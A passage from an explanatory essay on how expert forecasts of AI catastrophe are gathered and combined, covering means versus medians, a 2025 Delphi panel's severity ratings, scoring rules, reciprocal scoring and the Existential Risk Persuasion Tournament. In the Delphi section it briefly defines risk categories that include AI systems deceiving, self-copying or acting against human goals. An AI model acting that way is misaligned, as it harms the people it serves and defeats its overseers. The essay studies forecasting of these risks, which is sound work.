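A survey of typical researchers has the opposite weakness, because many of them may be giving first impressions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but know little about the central ideas of AI safety. Safety specialists know those ideas well, but worry about AI drew some of them to the field, so it helps to report the two groups' answers separately.

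### Turning many answers into one number

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 2%. The mean is their sum divided by five, 12.6%. A third method uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If *pᵢ* is the answer of expert *i* and there are *n* experts, the geometric mean of the odds is

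O = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n),

and the combined probability is O ÷ (1 + O). Here the five odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.1111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0297, which corresponds to a probability of 2.9%.

A headline could report 2%, 3% or 13% from the same five answers. The table shows what happens when one expert changes their mind.

| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
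|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 2% | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Middle answer rises from 2% to 5% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 2% | 20.6% | 4.4% |

The mean is defensible if each expert is equally likely to have the right view of the world and nobody can tell which one does. It also suits a calculation of expected deaths, in which a small chance that the most pessimistic expert is right should count heavily. A practical advantage is that the means of complete answers must total 100%, while medians may not. In the 2023 survey, academics' median probabilities for the five outcomes of HLMI were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which total only 75%.

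The mean's weakness is that it depends heavily on the highest answers. The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the 12.6 points. If that expert considered the question carefully, the mean should reflect that answer, but if 50% meant "I don't know", most of the result comes from an answer that wasn't a real estimate. On the basic extinction question, the mean of 16.2% is likewise above the median of 5% because a minority gave high estimates, and some of those may also have meant "I don't know".

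The median describes a typical respondent's view better than the mean does, and a few careless or dishonest answers can't easily distort it. But it ignores how far away the other answers are. If 51 experts say 1% and 49 say 90%, the median is 1%, and a government that saw only the median wouldn't know that almost half the experts expected a disaster.

The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when experts have different pieces of evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also has the advantage that if all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 12.6% to 18.2%, an increase of about 54% in the odds.

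The method is a poor choice when people can't express small probabilities reliably. In the table, the expert who moved from one in a thousand to one in a million cut the combined estimate by three-quarters, and the public test suggests that a change of format could have the same effect. A single answer of 0% makes the combined probability zero, whatever the other answers are. Analysts usually replace zeros with some small number, so the result depends on a number that none of the experts gave. If a fifth of the respondents answer 0%, choosing one in a million instead of one in a thousand reduces the combined odds about fourfold.

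## Delphi panels

A median or mean combines experts' answers without letting the experts learn from one another. They could meet and talk, but people in meetings tend to defer to whoever is most senior or most confident, and few like to change their minds in public. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to let experts exchange reasons without these pressures. A typical study has four steps:

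1. The organisers send every expert the same questions. The experts answer alone and explain their answers.
2. The organisers remove the names and send the whole panel a summary of the answers and reasons.
3. The experts answer again, and can keep or change what they said before.
4. The organisers repeat the second and third steps for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop moving, and then report the final answers.

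In an early experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. By the fifth round, they ranged from 167 to 360.

Anonymity should stop experts from deferring to a famous colleague, and it lets them change an answer without embarrassment. Revision should remove disagreements that come from a misread definition or from a fact that only some of the panel knew. Neither helps if the whole panel shares a mistake. Answers can also converge without becoming more accurate, because an expert who is unsure may move towards the average after seeing the summary, without having learned anything.

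### How the 2026 study worked

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The others came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Of the 272 experts, 102 worked at universities and only nine at leading AI companies.

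The 24 risks ranged from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but the people who rate a risk may be unusually worried about it. In a separate question, everyone could choose their three main concerns from the full list, which offers a partial check. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, and power centralisation second with 24%. Both also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the concerns but only 20th for severity.

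Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers, the anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. Their own earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the severity answers moved between rounds. The comments show that some experts changed their minds. One raised their ratings for competition between AI developers after reading that many severe disasters could start with companies cutting corners on safety. Another kept their second-round answer on environmental harm. The data are public, so someone could calculate the movement, but until then it's unclear whether three rounds gave a different result from an ordinary survey.

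For questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the organisers counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and enough of them matched it exactly. They set no such test for severity. Experts still differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe, so the percentages below are averages of widely differing answers.

### The severity scale

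For each risk, experts distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

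The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm. These are the top two levels, in shortened form:

| Kind of harm | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | up to 1 million deaths | more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | regional or national collapse, such as several cities without power | continental or global collapse, such as several countries without power |
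| Property damage | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion, with economic collapse |
| Environment | collapse of ecosystems, extinction of species | devastation of a continent or global ecological collapse |
| Toxic or malicious content | mass radicalisation, nationwide disinformation | civil wars, or people unable to tell what is true |
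| Unequal treatment | systemic oppression, conditions like apartheid | systemic oppression worldwide |
| Human and civil rights | systematic violations affecting up to millions of people | complete loss of rights, or violations across continents |
| Democratic norms | breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover | global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |
| Privacy | breaches affecting over a million people, widespread surveillance | a total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

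Several of these descriptions are hard to apply. In April 2025, a blackout left most of Spain and Portugal without electricity for much of a day. AI did not cause it, but a similar blackout caused by AI would fit the example of several countries without power. It would not be a "continental" collapse, and the financial loss, at a few billion dollars, would count only as severe. The political categories are also inconsistent. An authoritarian takeover of one country is severe, while a total surveillance state is catastrophic, even though it could also be confined to one country.

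The organisers originally set the lower limit for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. Six experts tested the survey, thinking aloud as they answered, and considered this limit too low. Some of the risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and other work on global catastrophes usually sets the threshold at $100 billion or more. The organisers therefore raised the limit to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. They decided against a sixth level to fill the gap because it would have made the survey harder to answer.

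The gap could greatly change an expert's answer. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that AI-enabled fraud will cost more than $100 billion in five years and a 40% chance that it will cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The expert's answer for "catastrophic" will be 10% if they count the middle range as severe and 50% if they count it as catastrophic. One panellist asked which category to use for losses in this range.

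The comments also show that some experts added up losses over time. One wrote that cyberattacks using AI already cost far more than "the $20b per year catastrophic economic impact level", which is $100 billion divided by five years. Anyone who reasons like this would consider a catastrophe nearly certain, even without a new disaster. If a tenth of those who rated weapons and cyberattacks put the probability of catastrophic harm at 100% for this reason, they would contribute 10 of the 21 percentage points in the panel's average.

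Another expert calculated that a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 would together lose $100 billion if AI put them out of work for a year. The expert objected that this would rank as a catastrophe on the scale even if society as a whole were flourishing. The scale has no rule on whether to subtract benefits. A third panellist asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or compare it with what would have happened without AI.

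### What the panel answered

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
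| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. With mitigations, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and every risk stayed above 5%.

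The ranking of risks depends on the measure. AI misalignment, in which systems act against human goals, was not among the top five for average severity, but experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, higher than for false information.

The organisers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the real one and recording how much the average changed. The intervals show how far the result depends on which experts took part, but they don't cover errors that the whole panel shares. The count of 18 is uncertain because the interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across that threshold. The figures are means, so if all 34 experts on environmental harm answered, one who changed from 0% to 100% would raise the average by almost three percentage points.

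The effect of mitigations is harder to interpret. The organisers kept the description of mitigations short to avoid influencing the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The panel's probabilities fell most for the risks that started highest. This could mean that those risks are easier to reduce, that work on them has already begun, or just that higher probabilities have more room to fall. Rating two scenarios side by side also tends to make experts give them different probabilities. One panellist noticed that the answers for overreliance shifted by about five points and wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

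### An even split gives 20%

An expert with no opinion about AI might put 20 points on each of the five levels. This would give a 20% chance of catastrophe, close to the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities.

Psychologists call this effect partition dependence. Probabilities shift towards an even split among whatever categories the organiser provides. In a 2005 paper, the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported five studies of the effect and concluded that people start with equal probabilities and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

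The panel clearly didn't just split its points evenly. An even split gives an average severity of 3 on the five-point scale, and dangerous capabilities scored 3.49. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, researchers also divided 100% among five outcomes, and they gave the worst one only 9% on average. But a partial pull towards 20% is quite possible. If *w* is the weight of the even split in the average answer, then

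reported probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × underlying belief.

A weight of one-quarter would affect the main results as follows:

| Result | Reported | Underlying belief if w = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, business as usual | 21.5% | 22% |
| Dangerous capabilities, with mitigations | 12% | 9.3% |
| The line that 18 risks reached | 10% | 6.7% |
| The line that every risk stayed above | 5% | 0% |

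The bias hardly changes the highest figure, which is already near 20%. The finding that every risk has more than a 5% chance of catastrophe is much less robust, because a panel would produce exactly 5% if a quarter of the experts split their points evenly and everyone else answered 0%. The bias would also make mitigations look less effective than the experts believe, by raising low answers.

The answers on AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, are a reason to take this bias seriously. The scale has no column for harm to AI systems, so the organisers told experts to adapt the one for human rights. Many found this difficult, and some said that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. One expert gave a probability above 99.999% that the risk amounts to nothing. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts because of these problems,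 but still counted it among the 24 risks that all stayed above 5%. Some panellists did fear real harm, including harm to people from misguided decisions about AI rights, so the bias may not explain the whole figure.

The study didn't test the effect, because all the experts used the same five levels. A simple test would be to merge "negligible" and "minor" for a random half of the panel, which would raise an even split from 20% to 25% per level. The organisers could also divide "catastrophic" at 100 million deaths. If the two new levels together received a much higher probability than the original one, the format would probably explain part of the original figure too.

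### Why the risks can't be added up

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

Saeri and colleagues reject this reading. They did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. The study's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), adds that the categories overlap and should not be combined into one figure.

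Correlation alone can greatly change the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose AI development has a 20% chance of going badly wrong, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of becoming catastrophic. If development goes well, none of them does. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now just under 20%.

Because the categories overlap, the same disaster can count under several of them. If a group used AI to make a pathogen that killed two million people, the attack would belong under weapons and probably under dangerous capabilities. It might also count under competitive dynamics, if a company had released the model too early, and under governance failure, if no regulator had stopped it. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms. Another rated lack of transparency low because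 other categories already covered its consequences, so the two experts could have expected the same events despite handling overlap differently in their ratings.

The combined chance of catastrophic harm from the 18 risks can't be lower than the largest single probability, so a person who accepts all the panel's averages should put it at 21.5% or more. This minimum is approximate because different experts rated different risks. The upper limit is 100%, as the 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%. The organisers could have narrowed this range by also asking about the chance of catastrophic harm from AI of any kind.

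Public summaries made these distinctions easy to miss. In University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), co-author Michael Noetel describes "at least a 10 per cent chance" of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. This is accurate, but the 10 per cent applies to any of the three outcomes, not to each one separately. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gives a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". That figure covers all ten kinds of harm, so it isn't a forecast of deaths.

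The same problem affects the claim in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Few people would accept a dam or a reactor with a 10% chance of killing a million people, but losses of more than $100 billion are not unusual. Several hurricanes since 2005 have each cost the United States more than that. Comparing the 10% figure with those frameworks would require a separate probability for deaths.

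### Comparison with other forecasts

The XPT's forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but its threshold of 800 million deaths was 800 times as high. Past wars give a rough idea of how much this matters. Each time the death threshold rises tenfold, the number of wars that reach it falls to about a third, so the number is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the threshold. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, a threshold 800 times as high would reduce the probability by a factor of about 28 (√800), from 10% to 0.35%.

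So the threshold alone could explain the gap between 10% and the XPT's highest figure. It could not explain the gap between 10% and the lowest, which would require a factor of 1,000. The calculation favors the Delphi panel because it treats the 10% as a forecast of deaths. The XPT's forecasters also answered before ChatGPT was released, when AI was much weaker.

The difference from LEAP's estimate is harder to explain. Multiplying the medians of LEAP's experts gives about a 16% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by the end of 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though its question had an earlier deadline, the same dollar threshold and a far higher death threshold. If the questions were otherwise alike, the Delphi figure should be lower.

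Several differences between them could explain this. The Delphi scale includes harms to rights, democracy and privacy, and some of its experts counted losses over five years instead of looking for a single event. The pull towards 20% may also have contributed. The panels also consist of different people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were specialists in AI risk without a forecasting record and may be more worried than the field as a whole. Putting both questions to the same panel would show how much of the difference comes from the people, but nobody has done this.

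Saeri and colleagues say their results are consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", and cite the Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. This is a weak test, because any probability between about 2% and 100% is within a factor of ten of 21.5%.

### How much would happen without AI

Little criticism of the study has been published so far. In June 2026, Vasco Grilo commented on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by co-author Peter Slattery, asking how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered every source of risk instead of only AI. He suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the dangers, but only become associated with them because people are building it into almost everything. Nobody had replied by 24 July.

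Grilo's question is a good one because the study has no strict causal test. Fraud, inequality and environmental damage were large problems before modern AI, and one panellist described the environmental risk as already severe without it. An expert might expect criminals to steal $150 billion with AI tools but think they would have stolen $120 billion without them. That expert could reasonably answer either that catastrophic harm is certain or that AI adds only $30 billion, which is below the threshold.

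The objection is weaker for dangerous capabilities, since the definition requires the harm to come from what AI systems can do, but some of the weapons and hacking tools would exist without AI. The organisers could test how much this matters by asking a random half of the panel about harm from all causes. If the two halves gave similar answers on fraud, the panel would mostly be describing an existing problem, whereas very different answers on dangerous capabilities would mean it was attributing a real increase in danger to AI.

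## Tournaments, markets and the scoring of distant questions

A Delphi panel lets experts reconsider their answers but doesn't normally reward them for being right, whereas forecasting tournaments and prediction markets do. Tournament organisers score forecasts against what happens and give prizes for good scores. In a market, people trade bets on an event, and the price serves as the forecast. Both methods need an outcome that arrives while people still care about the reward. Many of the forecasters will have died before a question about 2100 resolves, and nobody could receive a reward if humanity went extinct.

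### Scoring rules and small probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is "proper" if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Some natural rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a penalty of 0.42 (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) if they report 30%, but only 0.30 if they report 0%, so they have a reason to report a number they don't believe.

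Squaring the distance removes that reason. For a forecast *p* and an outcome *o*,

Brier score = (p − o)²,

and lower scores are better. The same person now expects 0.21 for an honest 30% and still 0.30 for 0%. If the true chance is *q*, the average Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Some researchers double the score, but this doesn't change who wins.

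The logarithmic score, or log score, is also proper:

log score = −ln(the probability the forecaster gave to what happened).

The two rules treat small probabilities very differently. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%. This is what various forecasts cost on average, compared with an honest 1%:

| Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
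| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.082 |
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

If the true probability of an event is 1%, the Brier rule penalizes a forecast of 0.1% no more, on average, than a forecast of 50.9% that a fair coin will land heads. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore has almost no reason to work out whether the probability of extinction is 1% or 0.1%, although the difference is 72 million expected deaths. The log rule penalizes the 0.1% forecast almost 90 times as much as the coin forecast. The Brier rule also penalizes a tenfold overestimate of the 1% probability a hundred times as much as a tenfold underestimate, while the log rule penalizes it about five times as much.

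In their 2022 proposal for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend the log score for this reason. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can make up for the Brier penalty on later questions, but the log score's penalty is infinite, so they can never recover from it. Organisers may be tempted to replace zeros with a small number so that a single careless zero doesn't ruin someone's record. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) changed forecasts of 0% to 0.1% for a different calculation. If a tournament did the same, it would treat a person who said 0% as more worried than one who said 0.01%.

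Karger and colleagues oppose scoring rules that penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because forecasters would then have a reason to exaggerate. They would rather collect honest forecasts and let policymakers decide how cautious to be. People who favor such rules argue that underestimating an existential risk is a much worse mistake than overestimating it.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* points out that even a proper scoring rule can fail to reward honest forecasts if the prize depends on rank. Suppose a hundred people all believe an event has a 10% chance, and only the best score wins a prize. If 99 of them say 10%, the last person would share the prize at best by also saying 10%, but would win it outright by saying 5% if the event doesn't happen, which they all consider 90% likely.

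### Rewards for predicting other forecasters

A scoring rule is of no use until somebody knows the outcome. For questions that will resolve too late or never, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose comparing forecasters with one another:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and randomly divide them into two separate teams.
2. The members of each team research and discuss the question among themselves.
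3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organisers compare each prediction with that median. The smaller the squared distance, the larger the prize.

Forecasters can learn how well they did within days, even on a question about the next century, if two teams each try to predict the other's forecast. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why the result can still be informative about the future. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on.

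Forecasters who are paid for matching each other's answers can settle on a careless estimate as well as a careful one. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win money only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without any thought, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, they all get paid and nobody gains by working harder. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

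This argument assumes that everyone who does the research will reach the same number. That is plausible for a question with good data and an agreed method, but much less so for extinction from AI, where well-informed people who have worked on the question for weeks differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A forecaster who knows this might do the research, then ignore it and pick a number between the camps.

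Critics can object that the method rewards forecasters for guessing each other's opinions. A forecaster who thinks her colleagues are too optimistic will win more by copying their optimism than by correcting it. Karger, Monrad and their co-authors reply that organisers should choose people with excellent records, whom nobody would expect to be badly biased. But such records mostly cover short-term questions, so a forecaster could respect her colleagues' skill and still expect them to be wrong about 2100.

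Private information raises a similar problem. If a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few people know, she has no reason to use it unless the other team has found it too. The paper proposes large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). A larger team wouldn't help with an unreleased model's test results, which nobody outside the company could find.

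The best evidence for the method is an experiment that randomly assigned people to different kinds of reward. Those rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those rewarded under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Their answers converged, and the researchers think the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. But the first experiment could measure accuracy only because its questions had known answers, so it can't show that the method works for events decades away.

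The 2022 proposal calls reciprocal scoring a "silver standard". It supports relying on the method only where it makes forecasts less erratic, less biased or better at predicting real outcomes, and it warns that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, was the first large attempt to use these ideas on AI risk. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar's summary reverses the two numbers, but there must have been more than 80 superforecasters, because its own table lists 88 who answered the AI questions.

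The tournament had four stages, and participants could revise their forecasts along the way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to study biological disasters, describes how participants first forecast alone and then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the mixed teams debated and forecast again.

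For dates after 2030, the organisers used a modified form of reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Only their predictions of others' answers counted towards the reciprocal score, so participants didn't have to hide an unusual opinion to do well, but they also had no direct reason from the score to make their own forecasts accurate.

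The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations. Karger and colleagues had proposed measuring how helpful an explanation is by comparing other people's Brier scores before and after they read it. If a reader moves from 10% to 30% and the event happens, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.49, and the explanation scores 0.32. If the event doesn't happen, the explanation scores −0.08. Like any score based on outcomes, this one can't be calculated for a question about 2100.

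These were the median forecasts for AI, using the tournament's definitions of catastrophe (the death of 10% of humanity) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors). The "best predictors" are the top 20% of each group by reciprocal score.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | | | |
| AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
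| Best predictors, experts (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Best predictors, superforecasters (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| **Extinction** | | | |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Best predictors, experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| Best predictors, superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |

The experts' probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction is eight times as high. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, cautions that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of such unlikely events, so the figures could be too high or too low. He also gives the forecasts for all causes together. Experts put the chance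 of catastrophe at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. At one point he mistakenly quotes the 6% and 1% extinction forecasts as the figures for AI, an error others could easily repeat.

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Both groups also said they would give AI the largest share if they had an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, to divide among the dangers.

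The superforecasters and experts didn't disagree mainly about whether very capable AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI in the tournament itself. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, making it six times the superforecasters' figure, compared with about nine times in the tournament. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 experts answered and the later question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

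People tend to assume that others think as they do, which is a simpler explanation for the best predictors' lower estimates than that people who understand others' views also understand the risk. An expert who put extinction at 50% and expected many colleagues to agree would have got a poor reciprocal score, even if 50% was right. The superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than the experts because they were better at predicting one another, not because they were better at predicting what experts would say. Many superforecasters know each other and have discussed forecasts for years, so their success may come from knowing one another's views rather than from skill at forecasting. With only five experts in the top fifth, one person could also change that group's median considerably.

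### Why the groups didn't converge

The participants had four months to argue and could win money by persuading one another, yet few changed their minds. If each group had treated the other's forecasts as evidence, their estimates should have moved closer together. The experts had some reason to lower their estimates when they learned that 88 superforecasters with excellent records put the risk much lower, and the superforecasters had some reason to learn from the specialists.

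Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because no result would soon embarrass them.

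The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks the danger will come from systems much more capable than those of 2022 should expect normal years followed by dangerous ones. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain this way. They fit the common tendency to assume that others share one's opinion.

Several participants blamed the tournament's format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One said that productive disagreements rarely happen in comment threads, and had wanted calls and live chat. Another had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous usernames. This participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten some of the details. But the adversarial collaboration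 that followed in 2023 gave people far more contact, including video calls, and its two camps hardly changed their views either.

Participants who were very worried about AI and those who weren't also gave similar answers to 45 questions about the near future, so events by 2030 can't easily show which group is right about 2100.

Their disagreement about AI may come from a broader difference in outlook. Participants who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some generally see the world as fragile and others see it as resilient. Discussing only AI systems is unlikely to change such an outlook.

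### How recruitment shaped the groups

Philip Tetlock's research team advertised the tournament on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a call to *participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*. The team asked interested people to answer questions about their views on existential risk. Of the experts who took part, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so experts recruited elsewhere might have given lower forecasts.

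This probably doesn't account for the whole gap. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that nuclear specialists in the tournament put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, seven times the superforecasters' figure. People in effective altruism usually consider nuclear extinction less likely than that. Specialists in general may give higher estimates, perhaps because they have spent years thinking about how their own subject could go wrong.

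Dropout may also have changed the groups, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another reader argued that spending months forecasting the end of the world is a stranger commitment for an academic than for a superforecaster, who might naturally do it as a hobby. The academics who joined and stayed may therefore have been unusually open to strange ideas, including AI catastrophe. The reader suggested giving participants a personality test and recruiting a comparison group of researchers in unrelated fields. Without a check of this kind, the 12% and 3% are best read as the views of about 30 people who chose to take part, rather than of AI experts as a whole.

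### The 2025 accuracy check

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Most of what they covered was less dramatic than extinction, including renewable energy, carbon capture, weapons and AI's scores on standard tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

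| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions in many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, and the size of the gap between their scores depends on the scoring rule. Their Brier penalties are almost the same (0.84 and 0.95), but their log penalties differ more (2.5 and 3.8).

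The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, whereas multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1. The results are a reason to take the experts' view of AI progress more seriously, but being right about how fast AI improves doesn't guarantee being right about how dangerous it will be.

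The two groups were nevertheless equally accurate overall. The experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

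Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them near the bottom 3% of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This result partly reflects the choice of questions, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

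The organisers had hoped to learn whether the most accurate short-term forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy in the tournament is therefore no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse. This result also doesn't support the low estimates from the people with the best reciprocal scores.

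The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so under a log score a yes would count heavily against the superforecasters, while a no would leave the two groups' scores almost the same.

### What markets add and distort

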